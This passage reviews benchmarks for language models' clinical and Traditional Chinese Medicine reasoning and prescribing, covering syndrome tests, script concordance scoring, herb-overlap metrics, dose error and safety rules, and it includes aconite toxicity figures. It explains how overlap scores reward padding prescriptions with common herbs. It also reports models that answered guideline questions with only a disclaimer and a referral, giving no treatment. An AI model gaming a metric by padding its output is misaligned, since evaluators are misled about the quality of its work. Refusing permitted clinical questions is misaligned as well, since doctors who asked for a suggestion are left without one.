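Written reasons are still worth scoring, because a doctor can check them against the patient. The scores cover only the reasoning that is expressed, a limit reflected in the title of *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026). Good written reasoning also doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. Brodeur's team had physicians use a ten-point scale for documenting clinical reasoning to score o1-preview's write-ups of 20 virtual patients, each at four stages. The model got a perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians in an earlier study. But at the first stage, it did not list significantly more must-not-miss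 conditions than the senior physicians did. The scale rewards writing everything down, which busy physicians often don't do.

### Splitting syndrome differentiation into tasks

TCM researchers have tried to score the steps between a patient's signs and the prescription. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Syndrome Differentiation Thinking Ability in Large Language Models*, took 200 cases from a published collection and set three tasks for each. The model first chose the pathogenesis (the mechanism of the illness, such as cold lodging in the channels and slowing the blood) from ten options. It then chose the syndrome, also from ten options. Finally, it received the correct pathogenesis and syndrome and wrote an analysis of the case.

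| Model | Pathogenesis | Syndrome | Written analysis (similarity to the expert's, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own model | 85.7% | 81.2% | 84.3 |
| BianCang | 59.3% | 65.4% | 69.6 |
| Qwen-max | 57.1% | 63.6% | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 57.7% | 53.4 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 36.3% | 78.2 |

GPT-4 got about three quarters of the mechanisms wrong, but its written analyses scored almost as high as those of the best other existing model. The similarity score converts both texts into lists of numbers and compares them, so it favours fluent text on the right topic, as Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The task also provides the two answers that are hardest to reach, so a model can restate them.

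Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably improve scores. It lowered GPT-4's syndrome score from 39.4% to 36.3%, and the main comparison uses the lower figure. Providing relevant reference passages helped more, raising Qwen-max's scores by about 15 points on pathogenesis and 14 on syndromes. Much of these models' difficulty seems to come from gaps in their knowledge of TCM concepts.

Many patients have more than one syndrome, which complicates scoring. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Assessment of ChatGPT-4.0 and ChatGLM Series in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, split the experts' diagnoses in 87 published cases of fatty liver disease into elements, such as liver stagnation and spleen deficiency. A model earned a point for each element it named. It lost no points for wrong additions, so a model that listed every common syndrome would have received full marks. They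 also counted how often a model confused TCM with conventional medicine. The February 2025 version of ChatGPT-4.0 did so in 32 cases, for example by giving "preventing liver fibrosis" as a TCM treatment principle.

A benchmark published in August 2026 does penalise guessing. For questions with several correct options, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment*, use this formula:

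score = correct options chosen / (all correct options + wrong options chosen)

If the reference answer for Mrs Wu were cold coagulation and blood stasis, a model that chose cold coagulation and qi stagnation would score 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.33. A model that selected all ten options would score 2 / (2 + 8), or 0.20.

The benchmark has 300 cases and scores 14 parts of each answer, from the cause of the illness to advice for the patient. The model chooses from options for four parts and writes its own answers for the rest. Two more scores measure how much of the key patient information the chain of thought covers and whether the facts it cites match the record. These scores should catch invented symptoms, but they do not test whether the conclusion follows from the facts. A model could do well on both by accurately citing Mrs Wu's tight pulse and her hot-water bottle, even if it then wrongly concluded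 that she suffered from heat.

GPT-5.2 scored highest on the cases, with 0.842 out of 1, followed by Kimi-K2 (0.837) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.834). On a separate test of basic TCM knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 0.657 and Gemini 0.957, so exam questions are a poor predictor of how well a model handles a case. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, scored 0.824 on the cases, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 0.788. But Qwen3-32B also judged most of the written answers, and model judges tend to prefer their own answers. Li, Guo and colleagues compared the judge's scores for 50 answers with those of three senior physicians and found a correlation of 0.81. All 50 answers came from Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison cannot show whether Qwen3-32B favoured its own.

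BianCang, the strongest existing TCM-specialised model in Chen's test, scored only 0.459 here. It was also one of the models that gave most patients the same diagnosis in the comparison with sixty physicians. Recognising the right syndrome in a list may be easier for it than producing a whole plan. Further training on TCM did not guarantee an advantage for larger models either. ShizhenGPT-32B scored 0.783 on the whole benchmark, below the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 0.808.

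The reference answers are more consistent than practitioners' judgements usually are. The two physicians who wrote them trained together on shared guidelines and reached a kappa of 0.83 on 50 pilot cases. The benchmark includes only patients whose records describe an improvement, and improvement is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

### Five models, and ten practitioners with one of them

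In March 2025, Liu and colleagues compared five models, before ten practitioners reviewed DeepSeek-R1's treatment plans. Each model answered 160 multiple-choice questions from China's TCM licensing examination three times and analysed 30 examination cases. Two senior physicians, both co-authors, scored the case analyses out of 20, with up to four points for the basis of the syndrome differentiation and up to three for the herbs.

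| Model | Questions correct | Cases (of 20) | Basis for the syndrome (of 4) | Herbs (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 17.31 | 3.86 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 65.6% | 16.16 | 3.79 | 1.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3% | 14.57 | 3.51 | 0.99 |
| Grok 3 | 50.6% | 12.40 | 3.34 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.5 | 52.5% | 10.02 | 2.37 | 0.63 |

Every model did better at justifying the syndrome than at choosing the herbs. Grok 3 earned 84% of the points for justification and 21% of the points for herbs. Either the models could explain a case but not choose a treatment for it, or they chose reasonable herbs that differed from the answer key.

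DeepSeek-R1's 30-point lead on the questions is hard to interpret. Liu's team suggests that the model had better access to Chinese medical literature. The questions may also have been in its training data, since old licensing questions are easy to find online. Its lead over Gemini on the cases was much smaller.

The ten practitioners then worked on five published cases, both alone and with a draft from DeepSeek-R1. They took 163 seconds per case with the draft and 479 without it. They accepted 297 of the model's 400 suggestions, modified 96 and rejected seven. If they worked on the cases alone first, some of the time saved may have come from already knowing them.

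Their changes did little to raise the total score, which was level with the model's own. On syndrome and treatment, the practitioners scored 3.65 alone and 4.31 with the draft, while the model scored 4.55 alone. On prescriptions, the pair scored 3.51 and the model 3.45. With only five answers from the model, neither difference between the pair and the model means much. Liu's paper nevertheless reports that practitioners working with the model outperformed both the practitioners alone and the model alone, and that their results were more consistent. But its table shows that the pair's scores varied more than the model's, with a standard deviation of 2.50 compared with 1.12. The practitioners may have made valuable changes that the rubric could not capture, such as adapting a formula to their own school, but the study offers no evidence of this.

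### Changing course after a treatment fails

All of these tests present a finished case, so they cannot show whether a model would abandon a diagnosis that no longer fits. Wang, Lin and colleagues built a test for this in *Learning from Expert-Corrected Misdiagnoses* (2026), using three books about TCM misdiagnosis and its correction. It contains 820 patients whose first treatment failed. In 58% of them, new symptoms appeared after that treatment, so the next doctor had to work out both what the illness was originally and what it had become.

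The model receives the patient's complaint and earlier treatments. It can then take up to ten actions, such as asking about sleep or examining the tongue. After each action, a program returns the recorded finding or replies that there is none. The model then gives the present syndrome, the first doctor's error and a new treatment plan. One score is the therapeutic momentum rate, the share of plans that keep a part of the failed treatment that the expert dropped. If Mrs Wu's first doctor had given her a cooling treatment that made the pain worse, a new plan that still cleared heat would count towards this rate.

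DeepSeek-Flash identified at least one of the first doctor's errors in 93.1% of the 141 test cases, but its plans kept part of the failed approach in 44.1% of the cases where that was possible. A model can evidently explain a mistake and then repeat it. However, the second score is stricter, because a plan could fail by keeping a single element that another expert might also have kept, while naming any one of several errors was enough to pass the first.

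The team then let the model improve its own instructions, which started out empty. After each round, the model compared its failures with the expert's written analysis in the book and proposed one short change. The change stayed only if it raised the overall score on at least one of two sets of cases and lowered it on neither. Nine rounds produced two lasting changes. One was an instruction to check that every part of the syndrome, such as cold or phlegm, had a matching part in the treatment, and not to continue a direction that had failed. The other was an instruction to use standard terms for treatment principles and remove irrelevant ones.

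| Score on the test cases | Empty instructions | Learning from right and wrong scores only | Learning from experts' analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct syndrome | 53.9% | 56.0% | 57.2% |
| Correct main treatment principle | 44.7% | 47.5% | 48.9% |
| Keeps part of the failed treatment | 44.1% | 38.5% | 38.2% |

The instructions seem to have helped a little, producing about five more correct syndromes among the 141 patients. The evidence that experts' analyses make better teaching material than scores alone is much weaker, since they produced fewer than two more correct syndromes than scores did, and each version went through the learning process only once. Some of the gain in treatment principles may come from using the terms the scoring program expected. Still, a doctor can read both changes in a minute and delete either one, which is impossible with a change to a model's parameters.

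### Script concordance: scoring a change of mind

Medical schools have a more direct way to test updating. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes a format based on the theory that doctors store knowledge in "scripts", which link illnesses to their typical features and treatments. Each new finding makes a doctor more or less confident in a script. The test presents a short, uncertain case and a possible diagnosis, then adds one finding. The candidate rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (very unlikely) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (very likely). In other versions, the candidate judges the usefulness of a test or treatment.

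Experienced physicians on a panel answer the same questions individually, and their answers become the scoring key. An answer's credit is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

Suppose ten gynaecologists are considering whether Mrs Wu has adenomyosis, and then learn that her womb is enlarged. Six choose +1, one chooses +2, and three choose 0 because fibroids can also enlarge the womb.

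| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 / 6 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 6 | 6 / 6 = 1 |
| +2 | 1 | 1 / 6 = 0.17 |

A randomly chosen member of this panel would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77, so experts score well below 100% on such tests. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), specialists averaged 76.7, residents 71.2 and students 51.6. A model that scores 68 on a similar test would be only about 9 points below that specialist average.

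In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Liam McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 of these questions from ten collections in several specialties and countries. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 came first of ten models with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. The team compared the models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 senior physicians. The models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or senior physicians.

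The models chose −2 and +2 too often, and too rarely rated a finding as making no difference. McCoy's team included irrelevant details that experienced doctors ignore, and ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025) reports that the models tried to give them meaning. An earlier version of the research, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, noted that o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did worse than GPT-4o. PcMED Project's summary suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible. That is possible, but o3 was also trained this way and ranked first.

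The scoring may also exaggerate the problem. In Mrs Wu's item, a model that answers +2 agrees with most of the panel that an enlarged womb supports the diagnosis, but it scores 0.17. A model that answers that there is no connection scores 0.5. A model that tends to choose the ends of the scale can therefore lose many points even when it gets the direction right. Reporting direction and strength separately would show how much each contributes to the gap.

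### When the panel is wrong

The argument for panel scoring is that good doctors often disagree, and allowing only one correct answer would penalise some of them. In Mrs Wu's item, the three gynaecologists who thought of fibroids had a sensible reason, and their answer earns half credit. Fournier and colleagues report that questions on which the panel varies somewhat separate experienced from inexperienced candidates better than questions on which everyone agrees, though very wide disagreement is noise. They also say that the best way to score the tests is still debated.

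The main objection to scoring answers by how many experts chose them is that the experts can share the same error. Suppose that one in ten women with certain symptoms has a disease, and a test is positive in 80% of women with the disease and 20% of those without it. Of 100 women with these symptoms, eight will have the disease and test positive, and 18 will test positive without having it. A positive result therefore raises the probability of disease from 10% to 8 / 26, or 31%. If all ten experts overrate the test and choose +2, "very likely", a model that calculates the correct figure and chooses +1 scores zero.

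Popular answers are wrong fairly often. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* used 1,426 case quizzes from the medical website Medscape. The respondents' most popular answer was correct in 85.0% of cases, and o1's in 94.3%. If the respondents had been a script concordance panel, a wrong answer would have earned full credit in 15% of cases. A selected panel should do better than a website's readers, and script concordance is meant for uncertain situations, whereas these quizzes had known answers. A panel of models is no more reliable. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, four model judges unanimously approved 31 responses, and the stricter of two clinicians rejected about a quarter of them.

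Where researchers have measured how common a disease is and how accurate its tests are, they can use those figures, rather than a panel's answers, to score how well a model revises a diagnosis's probability after a test result. Brodeur's team did this with five primary-care cases that 553 practitioners had also answered. o1-preview's estimates were mostly similar to GPT-4's, but for a heart stress test they were closer to the reference range than GPT-4's or the practitioners'. Nobody has comparable figures for how much a tight pulse should raise the probability of cold coagulation, so a script concordance test in TCM would depend entirely on its panel. If the panel came from one school, the test would score that school's habits as correct.

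### Models and physicians on difficult cases

On difficult diagnoses, models have often beaten physicians. NEJM Journal Watch describes a Google study of more than 300 published cases. The company's medical model, AMIE, listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians, even though the physicians had test results and AMIE had only the history. Brodeur and colleagues found an even larger gap in decisions about what to do next. On five management cases, o1-preview's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources and 41% for physicians using GPT-4. On six older diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and physicians scored 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant.

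Their most realistic comparison used the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two senior physicians and the o1 model, released in December 2024, gave diagnoses from the information available at each of three points. Two other physicians rated the diagnoses without knowing their source.

| Information available | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
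| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The figures show how often the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The model led throughout, but the physicians gained more from the additional information, improving by 20 to 22 percentage points while the model improved by 14, though they also had more room to improve. By admission, the first physician was only three patients behind the model. These results measure how many diagnoses were right at each point. Unlike script concordance, they do not measure whether each finding changed the judgement by a sensible amount, so a model can beat physicians here and still overreact to irrelevant details.

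Blinding worked reasonably well. Both raters usually answered "can't tell" when asked whether a person or a model had written a list. One rater guessed correctly for 14.8% of the lists and wrongly for under 2%, so that rater sometimes recognised the source. The other rater's guesses were mostly wrong.

Brodeur's team calls the model's abilities "superhuman", which is a strong word for a comparison with two physicians in one emergency department and with older results from other studies. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* summarises a 2026 test of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 standard cases. The models were good at the final diagnosis when they had all the information, but weak at listing possible diagnoses when they had little. This is compatible with the Boston result, where o1 was also least accurate at triage. Its lead was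 largest at that stage because the physicians found triage even harder.

Language models can compare less favourably with clinicians on ordinary outpatients than on famous diagnostic puzzles. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.2 structured clinical data and chest X-rays for 120 patients. The model matched the reference diagnosis in 65.0% of cases, compared with 90.8% for the physicians' primary diagnosis. The physicians saw the patients in person and could ask about anything missing from the structured data, so the gap reflects more than a difference in reasoning.

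## Scoring prescriptions: herbs, drugs, doses and contraindications

A program can quickly score a model's herbal prescription by counting the herbs it shares with a doctor's, but a pharmacist reviewing a prescription checks much more than this. China's rules on prescription review, gov.cn's *医疗机构处方审核规范* (2018), require a pharmacist to approve each prescription before a hospital takes payment or dispenses anything. The pharmacist checks that the prescription is legal, correctly written and appropriate for the patient. Software may help, but a pharmacist must manually review anything it flags or cannot assess. Herbal prescriptions now have their own standards, including Shenzhen's *Auditing standard of Chinese herbal medicines prescription* (2021) and the China Association of Chinese Medicine's *Technical specification for prescription audit* (2024).

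### What a prescription has to get right

In a TCM formula, the sovereign herb targets the main syndrome, ministers support the sovereign, assistants treat secondary symptoms or reduce toxicity, and an envoy directs or harmonises the rest. In Mrs Wu's first prescription, cinnamon twig would be the sovereign, because its role in TCM is to warm the channels, and angelica would be a minister. An overlap score counts any omitted herb as one missing herb, even though a version without cinnamon twig no longer follows the treatment principle and one without an envoy such as licorice may hardly differ.

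Doctors learn two lists of herbs that must not be prescribed together. The Eighteen Incompatibilities forbid combining aconite with pinellia, or licorice with *gan sui* (kansui) or the seaweed *hai zao*. The Nineteen Mutual Antagonisms forbid other pairs, such as clove with *yu jin*, a turmeric root. According to *Licorice-Yuanhua Herbal Pair Induces Ileum Injuries*, the Chinese pharmacopoeia, the official book of standards for medicines, prohibits the eighteen pairs, yet several classical formulas still in clinical use contain one. Haizao Yuhu decoction, for example, combines *hai zao* with licorice, as Dr Shen does. Some researchers want to relax the list. *Kansui-liquorice enhances the “water-expelling” effect of Gansui Banxia decoction in rats* argues that kansui and licorice are not absolutely incompatible, though a rat experiment cannot show that the pair is safe for patients. An evaluator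 can avoid this dispute by recording a forbidden pair as a breach of a professional rule and judging the likely harm separately.

Pregnancy restricts prescriptions further. *Prescription patterns and factors influencing the use of Chinese herbal medicine*, a study of pregnant women in Taiwan, advises caution in the first three months with motherwort and Shaofu Zhuyu decoction, which doctors also use for period pain like Mrs Wu's. Doctors sometimes decide that the benefit justifies the risk. *Staged topical herbal therapy for giant plasma cell mastitis in pregnancy* describes a woman with a large, inflamed breast mass that antibiotics had not controlled. Her doctors used herbs that TCM uses to move the blood, but applied them only to the skin and for no more than eight weeks. A scoring program that reads only the names of herbs cannot distinguish this treatment from one taken by mouth.

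The pharmacopoeia also sets dose ranges and classifies toxic materials. The 2020 edition lists 83, according to *'Risk-benefit' assessment for comprehensive safety evaluation of Chinese patent medicines*: ten strongly toxic, 42 toxic and 31 slightly toxic. Most pharmacopoeias permit only processed aconite roots, because heat breaks down the most poisonous alkaloids, according to *Aconitum carmichaelii* (Tan, Ooi and colleagues, 2026). China allows 3 to 15 g a day of *fuzi*, the processed side root, if the patient boils it before adding the other herbs. Its pharmacopoeia also calls for caution in pregnancy, and Tan and colleagues recommend close monitoring of patients with an irregular heartbeat or serious liver or kidney disease.

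A prescription with the right herb and dose could still be dangerous if the model leaves out the boiling instruction. Processed *fuzi* may legally contain up to 0.020% of the most toxic alkaloids, so 15 g could contain 3 mg. Tan and colleagues give 2 to 4 mg as a fatal dose of aconitine, the best known of these alkaloids, though the legal limit covers several of them and not only aconitine.

Doctors don't always keep to the range. *Systematic Evaluation of Toxicity of Aconite Based on Bibliometric Method* reports that daily doses above 50 g are very common in the clinical literature, mostly for stubborn diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. These doctors try to reduce the toxicity by boiling the root for longer and combining it with other herbs. A model that learns from them may therefore recommend doses that a pharmacist would stop. The same review found 16 reports of poisoning at normal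 doses, so a dose within the range does not guarantee safety.

Most of these checks have a counterpart in conventional medicine. Suppose Mrs Wu's gynaecologist is considering naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller.

| Check | Herbal prescription | Naproxen for Mrs Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | Do the herbs fit the syndrome and treatment principle? | Does it treat painful periods? |
| Choice | Is the formula a recognised one for this syndrome? | Does a guideline prefer another treatment? |
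| Dose | Is each herb within the pharmacopoeia's range? | Is the daily total within the approved limit? |
| Combination | Does it contain a forbidden pair? | Does she take warfarin, which would raise her risk of bleeding? |
| Patient | Is she pregnant? Does she have heart, liver or kidney disease? | Is she pregnant? How well do her kidneys work? |
| Instructions | Which herb must she boil first? | Should she take it with food, and for how long? |

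Doctors estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. When the kidneys work poorly, drugs that leave the body through them build up, so a normal dose can become an overdose. Naproxen can also damage weak kidneys further. Guidelines rank treatments by preference, but the ranking also depends on the patient. A hormone-releasing coil may be a good first choice for adenomyosis but a poor one for a woman who wants to become pregnant. A rater can only take kidney function and pregnancy plans into account if the case description includes them.

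### Counting shared herbs

Four measures compare a model's herbs with the reference:

- Recall is the share of the reference herbs that the model included.
- Precision is the share of the model's herbs that are in the reference.
- F1 combines the two, and is the herb overlap that Lingdan-V2's training rewarded: twice the shared herbs divided by the total in both prescriptions.
- Jaccard overlap is the number of shared herbs divided by the number of different herbs in the two prescriptions together.

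Suppose the reference prescription and the model's prescription each contain 12 herbs and share five. The model then adds 12 more herbs, two of which are also in the reference.

| | 12 herbs, 5 shared | 24 herbs, 7 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 5 / 12 = 0.42 | 7 / 12 = 0.58 |
| Precision | 5 / 12 = 0.42 | 7 / 24 = 0.29 |
| F1 | 10 / 24 = 0.42 | 14 / 36 = 0.39 |
| Jaccard | 5 / 19 = 0.26 | 7 / 29 = 0.24 |

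Recall improves even though ten of the twelve additions are wrong. Scoring on recall alone therefore rewards a model for listing extra herbs, and one that listed every herb in the pharmacopoeia would get a perfect score.

Padding a prescription with extra herbs raises F1 whenever the share of them that match is more than half the current F1. In this example the threshold is 21%, and only 17% of the additions matched. With three matches instead of two, F1 would have risen to 16 / 36, or 0.44, even though nine of the twelve additions were wrong. A model with a low score can therefore raise it by adding herbs that doctors use often, such as licorice and poria, without considering the patient. The leading models in the comparison with sixty physicians prescribed both herbs more often than the physicians did, though nothing suggests that an F1 reward caused this.

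Lingdan-V2 learned from such a reward. Its precision held steady as its prescriptions grew longer, so padding with default herbs is a poor explanation for the added length. Hua and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 37.0 out of 100 on a public benchmark, compared with 32.3 for DeepSeek-R1. Lingdan-V2 was much better at recognising a correct prescription, with an accuracy of 93.4%, than at writing one. The training reward included small terms for format and length but none for doses or forbidden pairs, so it directly encouraged the model to avoid a dangerous combination only when the reference prescription avoided it too.

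Evaluators can remove the incentive to pad prescriptions by fixing the number of herbs. Nie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Conditioned Dual Hypergraph Reasoning for Auditable Traditional Chinese Medicine Prescription Support*, had their system choose exactly as many herbs as the reference contained, which makes recall, precision and F1 equal for each case. But no doctor would have the reference's herb count, and the test doesn't measure whether the system would write prescriptions of a sensible length without it.

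All these scores depend on how a program reads the text. Chen and colleagues trained models to explain their reasoning before prescribing, and their scoring program often failed to find the herbs in the longer answers. For the same prescriptions from one model, Mistral-24B, F1 was 0.257 with the standard program and 0.727 when the program looked only for herbs followed by doses.

Matching herb names causes errors too. The Lingdan-V2 evaluation on real clinical cases counted two herbs as the same if one name contained the other. This sensibly accepts many spelling variants, but it would also match *chuanwu*, the raw main root of aconite, with *zhi chuanwu*, the processed form. A model that prescribed the raw root instead of the processed one would get full credit for an error that could kill the patient.

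### Why a perfect dose score can hide a poison

Doses should be scored separately because they can change what a herb does. Chen and colleagues give the example of rhubarb, which TCM doctors use in small doses to stop diarrhoea and in large doses to purge. The common measure is the mean absolute error, the average difference in grams between the model's dose and the reference dose. Studies usually calculate it only for herbs that appear in both prescriptions, since the others have no second dose to compare.

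Dose error can make a model that chooses herbs badly look good at dosing. Nie and colleagues found that prescribing the most frequent herbs gave an F1 of 0.18 and an average dose error of 2.9 g, while their best system reached an F1 of 0.31 with a larger error of 3.8 g. Common herbs probably have more standard doses, so doses are easier to predict for a method that matches few other herbs.

Cosine similarity is an alternative that includes the unmatched herbs. It treats each prescription as a list of doses, with zero for any herb that is absent, and measures how closely the proportions of the two lists match. A score of 1 means identical proportions. The table shows both measures for changes to Mrs Wu's first prescription, which contained 10 g of cinnamon twig, 15 g of poria, 6 g of ginger and 12 g of angelica.

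| Model's prescription | F1 | Dose error on shared herbs | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same herbs, with every dose doubled | 1.00 | 10.75 g | 1.00 |
| The original plus 30 g of Chinese yam | 0.89 | 0 g | 0.60 |
| The original plus 30 g of raw *chuanwu* | 0.89 | 0 g | 0.60 |

All three measures give the same score to adding Chinese yam, a common food, as to adding *chuanwu*, which has a recommended dose of 1.5 to 3 g. Tan and colleagues describe a man in Singapore who needed hospital treatment after taking a recipe with 30 g of *chuanwu*. Dose error doesn't change with either addition. Cosine similarity changes by the same amount for both, and it isn't affected by the doubled doses.

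Chen and colleagues use a composite score that gives 35% of the weight to dose accuracy (with a tolerance of 40%), 30% to F1, 15% to Jaccard overlap, 10% to a reasonable number of herbs and 10% to safety. The safety score starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 for breaking the Eighteen Incompatibilities, 0.3 for the Nineteen Antagonisms and 0.1 for a highly toxic herb. If dose accuracy covers shared herbs only, the prescription with yam would score 0.94 and the one with *chuanwu* 0.93. A weighted average like this lets high scores on the other components outweigh a potentially fatal mistake. It would be safer to fail any prescription with such a mistake and use the composite to compare the rest.

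Lingdan-V2's results also show that the measures don't always improve together. Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 from 34.2 to 50.7 and its cosine similarity from 34.2 to 49.5, both out of 100, but its dose error on shared herbs grew slightly, from 5.8 to 6.0 g. Cosine similarity rises when more herbs match, so most of its gain may come from better herb choice. The 14-billion-parameter version improved on dose error too, from 5.8 to 4.4 g.

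### Training for safety, and what two experts saw

In their September 2026 study, Chen and colleagues tried to build safety into the model. Training began with plain prescriptions, then added written reasoning from syndrome to herbs, then adjustments at follow-up visits. The last stage was preference training on pairs of prescriptions, one with a forbidden herb and one without. Two TCM professionals rated Mistral-24B's answers to 100 cases after each stage, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which stage had produced them.

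| After training on | Choice of herbs and doses | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions only | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Structured reasoning | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Follow-up visits | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Safety preferences | 4.6 | 4.8 |

In the paper's own figures, the first and simplest model scored highest at choosing herbs and doses, although the paper describes the later reasoning stages as consistently better. The differences are small, and the last stage scored almost as high, so the fair conclusion is that structured reasoning made prescriptions easier to check but did not improve them.

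The gain in safety is larger but hard to explain. On ordinary test cases, the rule-based program gave every model a perfect safety score at every stage, including the first. The experts must therefore have lowered the first model's score for something other than the herb pairs and toxic herbs on the program's list. They may have noticed unsuitable herbs or doses that the rules do not cover. A written safety check, which the first model's answers lacked, may also have reassured them. In one of the paper's examples, only the text around the prescription changes across the four stages. Rating the prescriptions without the explanations would separate these possibilities.

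The two experts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77. It is unclear which patients they assessed, because the paper says that half of the 100 cases were follow-up visits from the common test set but elsewhere says that this set contained only first visits.

A second test used 53 prompts designed to provoke forbidden combinations. Mistral-24B broke a rule in 34.0% of its answers after the first stage and 21.1% after the last. Gemma-2-9B's violation rate rose during the final stage, from 13.2% to 18.9%. The paper reports that the much smaller Mistral-7B beat GPT-5 on all three main measures, but on this one their violation rates were 27.1% and 28.5%, a difference of less than one prompt.

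Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking the model's finished prescription with a program is simpler and more reliable than this training. Such a program should catch every pair on its list, provided it recognises the names. But detecting that a cooling herb is wrong for Mrs Wu's cold pain still requires a clinician or a much more capable program.

### Acceptable prescriptions with little overlap

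Clinicians are also needed to recognise good prescriptions that differ from the reference. Another doctor might treat Mrs Wu's cold coagulation with Shaofu Zhuyu decoction, a textbook formula for cold and stagnant blood in the lower abdomen. Of its ten herbs, only angelica and ginger appear in her first prescription, so F1 would be 2 × 2 / (10 + 4), or 0.29. A careless prescription of the same length that included both herbs would get the same score.

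The July 2026 study by Nie and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgement. Its system uses hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join several items. In one hypergraph, a link might connect cold pain, a white tongue coating and a tight pulse with the syndrome of cold coagulation. A second hypergraph links the syndrome, the treatment principle and similar past cases to the herbs. A language model reads the patient's record and adjusts the strength of the links, so a doctor can see which ones led to each herb.

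On 300 benchmark cases, the system reached an average F1 of 0.311, against 0.258 for the language model Qwen2.5 when it wrote prescriptions directly. Adjusting the strength of the links for each patient added almost nothing, since a version with fixed strengths scored 0.310. Removing similar past cases lowered F1 the most, to 0.243. The treatment principle also mattered, and a poorly chosen one was worse than none. When the system used its own predicted syndrome, F1 was 0.298 without a principle and 0.255 with the principle most often paired with that syndrome.

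Ten TCM physicians then reviewed the system's prescriptions for 50 real patients with pneumonia. They considered 74.0% pharmacologically correct and acceptable, even though overlap was low, with an F1 of only about a third. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%.

It is also hard to say whether 74% is good. The physicians did not rate the prescriptions the patients had actually received, so there is no human score for comparison. MYCIN's early approval rate of about 75% was just as hard to interpret until specialists rated human prescribers too.

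Nie and colleagues also report that in 89.4% of cases, more than half the herbs were correct and so was the prescription decision. If "correct" meant identical to the reference, and the prescriptions were equally long, average F1 would have to be at least 0.45. The physicians must have accepted many herbs that were not in the reference. That may well be reasonable, but it means the figure reflects clinical opinion rather than overlap with the reference.

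### Following guidelines, or declining to answer

A clinical guideline is a reference that does not depend on one doctor's habits. For *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*, Zhao, Lai and colleagues (2025) wrote 150 questions from ten Chinese medicine guidelines, one of which covers pain from endometriosis, a condition related to Mrs Wu's. Forty questions were about choosing a treatment to fit a syndrome, 80 were about particular prescriptions and 30 were about theory. TCM experts scored the accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

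| Model | Score in Chinese | Score in English | Chinese answers with a safety disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.50 | 4.27 | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.41 | 4.18 | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.07 | 3.67 | 66.0% |
| ChatGLM-4 | 4.02 | 2.87 | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.01 | 3.02 | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.57 | 2.62 | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, extended reasoning | 3.39 | 2.67 | 80.0% |
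| Moonshot-v1 | 3.21 | 2.42 | 100% |

Every model did better in Chinese than in English, so a study that tests TCM prescribing only in English probably underestimates the models. On the 40 questions that required a treatment for a syndrome, the differences between models in Chinese could have arisen by chance. Asking the models to justify their answers to these questions improved accuracy somewhat. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested here.

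Zhao and colleagues found two common faults in low-scoring answers. Some were too general and did not address the patient's symptoms. Others contained a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to advise and a recommendation to see a doctor, but no treatment. Adding a disclaimer to the advice did not in itself lower scores, since DeepSeek-V3 did this in most of its answers and still came first.

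Answers like these score much the same as harmful ones on an accuracy scale. A model that tells Mrs Wu to see a doctor and a model that recommends 30 g of *chuanwu* could both receive 1 out of 5, because neither follows the guideline. Yet the second answer could poison her, while the first only fails to help a doctor who wanted a suggestion.

### Omissions, additions and severity

Evaluators can separate such cases by recording whether the model left something out (an error of omission) or added something wrong (an error of commission), and how much harm could follow. Both kinds of error can be trivial or serious, for drugs as well as herbs.

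| Error | Slight | Serious |
|---|---|---|
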